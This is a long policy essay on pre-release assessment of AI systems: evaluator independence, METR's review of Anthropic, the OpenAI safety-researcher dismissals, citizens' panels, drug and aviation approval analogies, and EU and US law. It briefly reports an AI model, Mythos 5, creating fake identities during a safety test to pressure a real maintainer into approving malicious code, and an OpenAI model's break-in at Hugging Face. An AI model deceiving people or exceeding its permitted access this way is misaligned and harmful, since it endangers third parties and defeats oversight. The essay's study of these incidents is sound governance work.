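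Companies can together do too much harm even if they all agree to test first. If five developers each tested a similar voice-cloning app on a separate group of 2.5 million people, they would expose 12.5 million, which is more than the 10 million needed to learn the answer for certain. The expected cost of the tests would be $1 billion, but the information would be worth $800 million. Limits should therefore apply to the total number of test users across all companies testing the same capability, and the companies should have to share what they learn.

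## Who should conduct the assessment

A regulator that limits or approves a release needs an assessment it can trust, but the people who know most about a new capability usually work for the company that wants to sell it. People who gain nothing from the sale tend to see much less of the system. Since no assessor is both fully informed and disinterested, it makes sense to ask which part of an assessment each can do well.

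| Assessor | What it can see | What it knows best | What it stands to gain or lose | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Unreleased models, training records, usage data | How the system works | Revenue and reputation | Testing the system; monitoring it after release |
| A government institute | Whatever developers share or the law compels, plus secret intelligence | Threats to national security | Little from sales, though ministers may want to please or punish the industry | Security tests; drills with hospitals and banks |
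| A paid outside evaluator | Whatever its contract allows | How several companies' models compare | The next contract | Repeating the developer's tests; checking its safety case |
| University researchers | Mostly products already on sale | How to run trials with people | Publications, grants and sometimes company funding | Measuring effects on users over years |
| People likely to be affected | Their own workplaces, families and habits | How they would respond | Protection from harm, or from competition | Finding risk pathways; judging which harms are acceptable |

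The developer's own tests are essential because nobody else can run a model while it is still in training. OpenAI could tighten its controls over Astra as soon as it suspected a critical capability, whereas an outside body would first have had to ask for the evidence. But a developer has the strongest reasons to stop looking once the results are good enough to release the model. It is especially likely to overlook harm to people who never appear in its usage data, such as the victims of voice-cloning fraud.

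University researchers are better at measuring what a system does to people, and they can follow participants long after a company has moved on to its next product. But they need the developer's help to study anything unreleased, and that help can compromise their independence, particularly if the company also designs or funds the trial.

People likely to be affected know things that no test of a model could show. A hospital switchboard operator knows which patients never pick up, and a recruiter knows how many applications people read on a busy day. But they also have their own interests. An actor who earns a living from voice work has a reason to overstate the dangers of voice cloning, and a clinic that wants to use the technology has a reason to understate them.

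### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside evaluators depend on what a developer lets them see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026. It wanted to know how much faster the company was improving its models than before, and how much of the speed-up came from AI. If models help to build their successors, assessors could have less and less time to study each new model.

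METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, so the project took roughly half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR still got more access than it had expected.

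Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the benchmarks alone aren't enough to tell whether the speed-up was slight or nearly threefold.

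METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if people work much faster on individual tasks, the company may not produce better models at a similar rate, because experiments still have to wait for computing power and many fail.

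The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

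That reason is plausible, since every rival would like to know how a company doubled its pace, and a faster race would leave less time for assessment. But a company could use the same right to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers would have no way to tell. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it. A second evaluator or a government institute could also read the unredacted version and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

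Redactions on this scale are avoidable. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Companies may consider it more important to keep their research methods secret than their agents' misbehaviour.

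### Where METR disagreed with the company

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the factor at less than two. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

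In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the previous report in May. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

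In both cases, the outside reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but found serious faults in how the company had supported or presented it. Finding such faults is useful because they could lead to a wrong conclusion about a more dangerous model. But the second review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered, by which time METR had tested a newer one. A review that late can't affect the decision it examines, though it can improve the next assessment.

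### Kinds of access

Developers can offer evaluators several kinds of access, each of which answers different questions.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the system behaves with its safeguards on | Most university trials of chatbots |
| A finished model before release | Whether it has dangerous abilities, while the developer can still withhold it | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 |
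| Internal models and their raw reasoning | Whether a model considers actions that its final answers don't mention | METR's work with four developers in early 2026 |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company's own account is accurate | METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic |

An evaluator may have one kind of access but not another. In the autumn assessment, METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, but did not request or receive the chance to try the unreleased models.

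In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Even this access would not suit a researcher studying slow effects on users, who would need to follow the same volunteers for years. Working inside the company would help little with that, especially as Anthropic deletes most of the relevant data after 30 days.

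Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Sharing confidential information with more people makes a leak more likely, and METR's *Updates* include two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. Evaluators can also cause harm directly. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said that its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Outside evaluators need the same precautions as developers when they test a dangerous model.

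### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free credit, in the form of tokens, for using their models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so METR is accepting something worth millions of dollars. Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees, and that some of its money came through a RAND programme financed by a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

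SE Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. This seems too harsh about METR's willingness to criticise, given its two reviews of the company's risk reports, but it is fair about METR's lack of power. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion and could only tell the public. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

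Financial dependence is easier to fix than this dependence on the company's goodwill. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably pay for its own tokens. But Anthropic would still decide whether to let METR's staff in.

The choice of evaluator matters for the same reason. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. Standards would exclude the worst candidates, but a company could still pick the most agreeable of the qualified ones. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could make the choice less dependent on management. The Trust was authorised to request an external review of the August report. The blogger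 thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so and thought it should next time.

A better system would have every developer pay into a common fund, from which a public body would hire evaluators and assign them to companies. An evaluator's next job would then not depend on the company it had just examined. Developers could still object to an evaluator, for example because it also worked for a rival, but they would have to give their reasons in writing.

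The agreement should also set a publication date that falls before the release decision. Even if the evaluator has the right to publish, its findings are of little use to that decision if the company can spend months negotiating redactions. If the two sides can't agree in time, the evaluator could publish its conclusions and a list of the disputed passages, then publish the evidence later.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

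Evaluators inside a company also rely on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers denied wrongdoing a week later in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee.

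OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reason.

The researchers describe events differently. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its model's break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned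 that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company does need to dismiss people who leak secrets, and a safety researcher could leak them with good intentions. But even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who work with evaluators risk dismissal if they misjudge what they may share. Cautious employees will then say too little, and the evaluator may never learn what they left out.

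Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing with the evaluator, before the work starts, on which subjects staff may discuss. They could also let a third party investigate any alleged breach. Neither measure would protect an in-house team whose managers no longer want its work. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. The work may well continue, but staff who assess their employer's product can always lose their jobs or their team, so their findings need an outside check.

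### Consensus conferences and citizens' panels

Specialists can estimate how much fraud a voice-cloning app might cause, but they have no special authority to decide how much fraud is acceptable in return for giving patients their voices back. Denmark developed a well-known way to put such questions to ordinary people, the *consensus conference*. Its parliament set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, and the board held its first conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture.

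The board at first found panel members through newspaper advertisements, and later by writing to a random sample of the population. From the people who replied, it picked about 14 with a mix of ages, occupations and education. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject and deciding what to ask. Then they questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report that they could all support. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not change the panel's opinions.

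Some of these reports seem to have influenced policy. After the 1987 conference, parliament excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a national research programme. After a conference on food irradiation in 1989, it decided to allow the treatment only for dried spices. Politicians may have been leaning that way already in both cases, so it is hard to say how much the panels changed. The panels did, however, advise a parliament that had asked for advice and was about to make a decision. The government withdrew the board's funding in 2011, and the board continued as a private foundation.

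A more recent panel had no such connection. In November 2023 the British campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 people by lot for a People's Panel on AI. They attended public events held alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit and then wrote recommendations, which included creating a global body to govern AI, giving citizens a central role in British decisions about it, and supporting people whose jobs it displaced. But no minister or company had promised to act on the recommendations or respond to them, and the panel had no evident effect on policy.

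Timing can be a problem for citizen panels even when a government supports them. During its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI over three weekends from February to April 2024. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act on 13 March, before the panel had finished.

Small panels can also miss people whose views matter most. If organisers pick 14 people entirely at random, a group that makes up 5% of the population has a 49% chance of having nobody on the panel. With 60 people, the chance falls to about 5%. Patients who are losing their speech make up far less than 5% of the population, so the organisers of a panel on voice cloning would have to invite some deliberately, as members or as witnesses.

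A panel would be most useful to assessors before the trials begin, because once the results are in, everyone can more easily argue for the standard that produces the answer they want. The panel could recommend, for instance, whether a developer should count an hour of worry among pensioners as a harm, and what rate of fraud should stop a limited release. The developer would have to publish a reply to each recommendation before going ahead.

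### Dividing the work

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation, describes several competing proposals for who should conduct the assessment: placing evaluators inside companies, certifying private assessors, creating one independent testing body, and having a government body approve systems before release.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours evaluators inside companies and has compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Such evaluators would see problems early enough for the developer to fix them. But as SE Gyges replies, bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. An evaluator who shares an office with the same engineers for a year may also come to see risks as they do, so it would be sensible to rotate evaluators regularly.

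Private assessors, often called independent verification organisations, could grow in number as demand rises. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California passed one law in September setting standards for them and another creating a registry of evaluators. Developers could shop around for the most lenient assessor. A certificate may also cover only what is easy to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Under a similarly narrow rule, a voice-cloning app could earn a certificate for its consent checks even if nobody had examined its effect on hospitals.

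A single independent body or government agency would not have to compete for clients and could compare results across companies. But if it overlooked a type of harm, there might be nobody else looking for it, and a hostile government could weaken every assessment by cutting the body's budget. Congress closed the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the Danish Board of Technology lost its state funding in 2011.

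Dividing the work by task would make better use of each assessor's strengths. For voice cloning, the developer would test the app and publish its predictions, and an evaluator it had not chosen would repeat the tests that the release decision depended on. University researchers would start following users before the release and continue for years. A government institute would run the drills with hospitals and banks. But everyone could do their own part well without anyone noticing a gap between the parts, so one institution has to be responsible for the combined assessment. A government institute seems the best candidate because it can bring in evidence from several companies and already deals with hospitals and banks.

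All of these proposals need more qualified evaluators than there seem to be. METR has run pilot assessments with five developers. If it ran a project like the autumn one at each of them every quarter, it would need 12 or 13 full-time people, more than a third of its staff, to answer a single question about each company. AI companies also try to hire these evaluators. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

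Repeatable tests would help, because less experienced staff could run them once specialists had designed them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said such tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. The shortage of experts is probably less severe for studying long-term effects on users. Universities already employ many psychologists, economists and epidemiologists who know how to follow thousands of people for years, and most of them could start without access to a company's research secrets. They would need a version of the product before release, permission to recruit its first users, and funding that continues even if the developer loses interest in the model.

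## What the law can require before release

A developer can skip most of the work described so far unless a law requires it. The strictest kind of law is *approval regulation*, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has evaluated tests of it and approved it. The United States regulates new drugs and aircraft this way. The economic case for testing before approval assumes that the regulator can do its job, and the history of drug regulation gives some idea of what that involves.

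### How drug approval works

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug after checking only its taste, look and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, but the agency had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the agency 180 days and made companies prove that their drugs worked. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes these laws and proposes regulating AI on similar lines.

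A company needs the FDA's permission to start testing a drug on people. It then runs the trials in phases and submits the results. The agency's experts take 6 to 10 months to approve or refuse the drug. After approval, the FDA can demand more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the FDA's drug approval system is strong because it combines mandatory tests with a veto. Companies follow the agency's rules for trials because they can't sell a drug without its approval. They will also need approval for their next drug, so a reputation for honest testing is valuable.

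The FDA's hold over a company weakens once its drug is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. This matters because, in some fields, the agency now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate outcomes, such as shrinking tumours. If the follow-up never happens, nobody finds out whether the surrogate correctly predicted a benefit to patients.

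An AI regulator would probably have to rely even more on follow-up studies, since habits and institutions can take years to change. It could keep some leverage over developers by granting approvals that expire after two years unless the developer has delivered the promised study.

### Where AI fits the drug model badly

Every packet of an approved drug contains the same molecule, but an AI model can change after release. Customers can train it further or connect it to other software, and the developer may update it every few weeks. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes need a new approval. The changes also make evidence harder to combine. Doctors can pool reports from thousands of patients who took one drug, but reports about a chatbot that changed six times in a year may describe rather different products.

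Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unapproved drug usually does no harm while it sits on a shelf. An AI model can do damage before anyone sells it if someone steals its weights, which is a reason to start regulating during development. Responsibility is also harder to assign for AI models than for drugs. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model may affect the risks more than the developer does, but it knows much less about how the model works.

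Critics' most serious objection concerns harms whose odds nobody knows. Drug regulators have a good idea of where to look, because side effects such as liver damage are well understood and have decades of statistics behind them. With AI, people can describe some harms but have no basis for estimating how likely they are, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Testers tend to study what they can already imagine. For example, the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis did not include a bad enough fall in house prices.

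This objection is strongest against using approval to prevent catastrophes, which is the purpose most supporters of approval have in mind. Slow harm to individual users fits the drug model better. Trials can already measure effects such as loneliness and dependence on a chatbot, so a regulator could require a six-month trial of a companion chatbot much as the FDA requires trials of a sleeping pill. The drug model works less well for harm to wages or to trust in telephone calls, because much of that harm falls on people outside the trial.

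Regulators also need to know what companies are doing. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody watches AI developers that closely. However, training a leading model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, and the owners of data centres could detect it. Carpenter and Ezell expect that if the cost falls, many smaller developers will train such models and be harder to supervise.

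"An FDA for AI?" (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) concludes that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet but could develop. Drug approval took most of a century to reach its present form, and lighter rules for AI could teach regulators how to define products and test them. The paper acknowledges that the worst harms might come before regulators have learned enough, and be hard to recover from.

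### An aviation-style scheme

*Certified Safe* mostly copies the way the Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. When the proposal appeared, US commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. For AI, the scheme has five stages:

1. The developer tells the regulator how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above 10²⁶ calculations go on to the next stage, with some flexibility for unusual designs.
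2. The developer applies for permission to train the model. It describes the design, the safety and security measures, and how capable it expects the model to be at several points during training.
3. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
4. The developer runs the experiments. If the regulator accepts the results, it issues a document stating how the developer may release the model.
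5. After release, the developer keeps up the required safety measures, and the regulator can order a recall.

Developers have a reason to make the second-stage predictions accurate. A developer that overestimates its model's capabilities has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks having to pause training. The regulator also learns how well the company understands its model before anyone outside the company has used it.

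The list of requirements is the weak point because nobody has a complete list of the ways AI can fail, whereas engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can. Some requirements may also have no reliable test. Long-term effects make this harder still, because checking that a model does not weaken its users' writing, for example, would take a trial lasting many months.

Computing power is also a poor guide to social effects. A voice-cloning model needs a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ calculations, so it would fall outside the scheme unless the regulator used its discretion to include a new kind of output. A fixed limit goes out of date even as a guide to general ability. On a widely used test of knowledge, a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters beat the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

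### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but it defines risk unusually broadly. Under Article 3, a "systemic risk" can include foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

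Developers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

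A code of practice published in July 2025 offers companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign the part on safety agree to write a safety framework. They also agree that they will normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model before releasing it, though they do not have to wait for an answer.

Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole, so a company might have to examine whether its chatbot makes people dependent. But the company makes the first judgement about whether that risk is systemic. The code doesn't require a study lasting years, and the Act allows evidence of long-term effects but doesn't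 require it.

Under the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, the developer must check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements, usually without an outside inspector. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish this sort of entry requirement from approval regulation, in which a regulator uses the test results to decide whether the system can be sold.

Some organisations that use a high-risk system must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. They have to describe:

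- how they will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it may affect, and how it could harm them;
- how staff will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The publicly owned rail company that wanted AI to rank its job applicants would probably have to do this. The exercise would make the company think about rejected applicants, who are easy to overlook. But it covers only one organisation's use of one system, so it would miss what happens when every employer ranks applicants with the same software, and it requires no trial or forecast. The rules for such uses were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

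The Act covers voice cloning mainly by requiring developers to mark synthetic speech as artificial in a form that software can detect. This may help telephone companies block some calls, but the Act doesn't require anyone to estimate, before release, how many pensioners will lose money to voice-cloning scams.

### The US government's voluntary framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It told several agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered". It also ordered a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this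 part authorises compulsory licensing.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes the irony that the order rejected the idea of an FDA for AI while starting to build the test that a compulsory system would need. The test covers only hacking, and 30 days is too short to learn anything about jobs, skills or trust.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next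 day.

By Anthropic's account, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including some already on sale, could do the same. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Others suspect different motives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, and that the order continued an older quarrel over military use of the company's models.

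Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement at once by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without consulting the public. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the law is a strained fit for this use, partly because the Trump administration had itself repealed the rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

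### Whether this amounts to licensing

On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had permitted a broad launch. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but has not published it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. It also warns that a president could use secret rules to favour allies or punish critics. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June controls the worst version of licensing, because they came after release and followed no agreed test. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says the administration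 couldn't lawfully require a licence without authority from Congress.

The claim is mostly right about the government's power. A company that ignores a request can lose its product overnight, so it has a strong reason to ask first. But approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, combines a veto with tests that every company must carry out. In June the US government exercised something close to a veto over Anthropic's Fable 5, though no public rule specified which test the model had to pass, how long a decision would take or how to appeal. The system therefore has many of the drawbacks of licensing but produces little evidence that outsiders can use, and none about slow effects on society.

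*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### State laws

Three states have passed their own laws. The table combines details from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

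| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

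The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The three laws address severe misuse and loss of control, and none requires evidence of long-term social or economic effects.

California's law requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessments of "catastrophic risk" by the time it releases a new model. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition would probably not cover fraudsters using cloned voices to steal over $1 billion through a million separate calls, or a gradual loss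 of jobs or skills, however large.

The state still has to decide how to put much of the law into practice, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) predicts that those choices will influence AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad. A modest improvement would be to ask developers to publish what they know about slower effects as well as catastrophic ones. Developers wouldn't have to prove anything, and researchers would at least know which questions each company had studied.

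### Bills in Congress

Federal proposals have become much stricter within a few months. In July 2026, members of both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and would set national standards to avoid rules that differ by state (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

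By early December there were three serious bills, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, even before internal use |
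| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is approval regulation in the full sense. The SAFE AI Act comes close because it would let the commerce secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. One of its sponsors, Republican Celeste Maloy, says companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

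The required evidence is still about danger. None of the main provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would make a developer produce evidence about effects on wages, skills or emotional dependence. But one provision of the SAFE AI Act might help researchers study these effects, by letting the government's AI testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If a new generation of models arrived every two years instead of every few months, researchers could finish a long trial while its results still applied.

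The SAFE AI Act's power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is a long time in AI, but a regulator needs time to hire people and write standards. Those months would be a good time to start long studies of models already in use.

### The case against prior approval

Critics object most strongly to delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Experts estimate that delays to this and related drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. People blame the FDA when a drug harms someone, but rarely for deaths that a drug would have prevented, so it tends to be too cautious.

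Delay would be more harmful for AI in one respect, because models last only 10 to 15 months before something better replaces them. A review as long as the FDA's usual 6 to 10 months would use up at least 40% of that time. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, adds that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

Supporters can reply that patients usually have other options while a model is delayed. While the public waited for GPT-5.6, it could still use GPT-5.5, so it missed only the improvements between the two. Reviews can also be quick. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to permission for a broad launch in 12 days.

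A 12-day review can test a model's hacking ability, but it can't detect a harm that takes a year to appear. To study slower harms without delaying release, regulators can allow a model on sale after a short review and require the company to pay for a long study as a condition of keeping it on sale. They could also require long trials only for new capabilities, such as voice cloning, and not for every model that has them.

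Critics also expect approval to favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a long wait. *Certified Safe* would exempt models below its computing threshold and suggests subsidies for smaller firms, and the FRONTIER Act's original version set lighter duties for smaller developers. These measures would protect most start-ups but do little for a university laboratory that wanted to publish a powerful open model. They would also leave a gap, since a small company can build a harmful companion chatbot or voice-cloning app. A fairer rule would scale the required trial to the product's expected number of users, so that a small firm could start with a small trial.

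Castro argues that foreign developers would continue anyway, and that Americans could download their models. Another Lawfare analysis makes a similar argument about export controls. On OpenRouter, a large service offering many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, despite US chip restrictions. Access to foreign models is a serious problem for any rule meant to keep hacking tools from criminals. It matters less for effects that depend on mass use, because most people use whatever is in their phone's app store, which a government can regulate.

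The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring. Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States. According to Carpenter and Ezell, Europe moved towards the stricter American rules, and the two did not compete by lowering their standards.

The danger of political abuse is harder to dismiss. Castro warns that companies would compete to please officials rather than to build good products. But the Fable 5 episode happened without a licensing law, so not having one protects companies poorly. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model only with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A clear statute like this would give a company more protection than it had in June.

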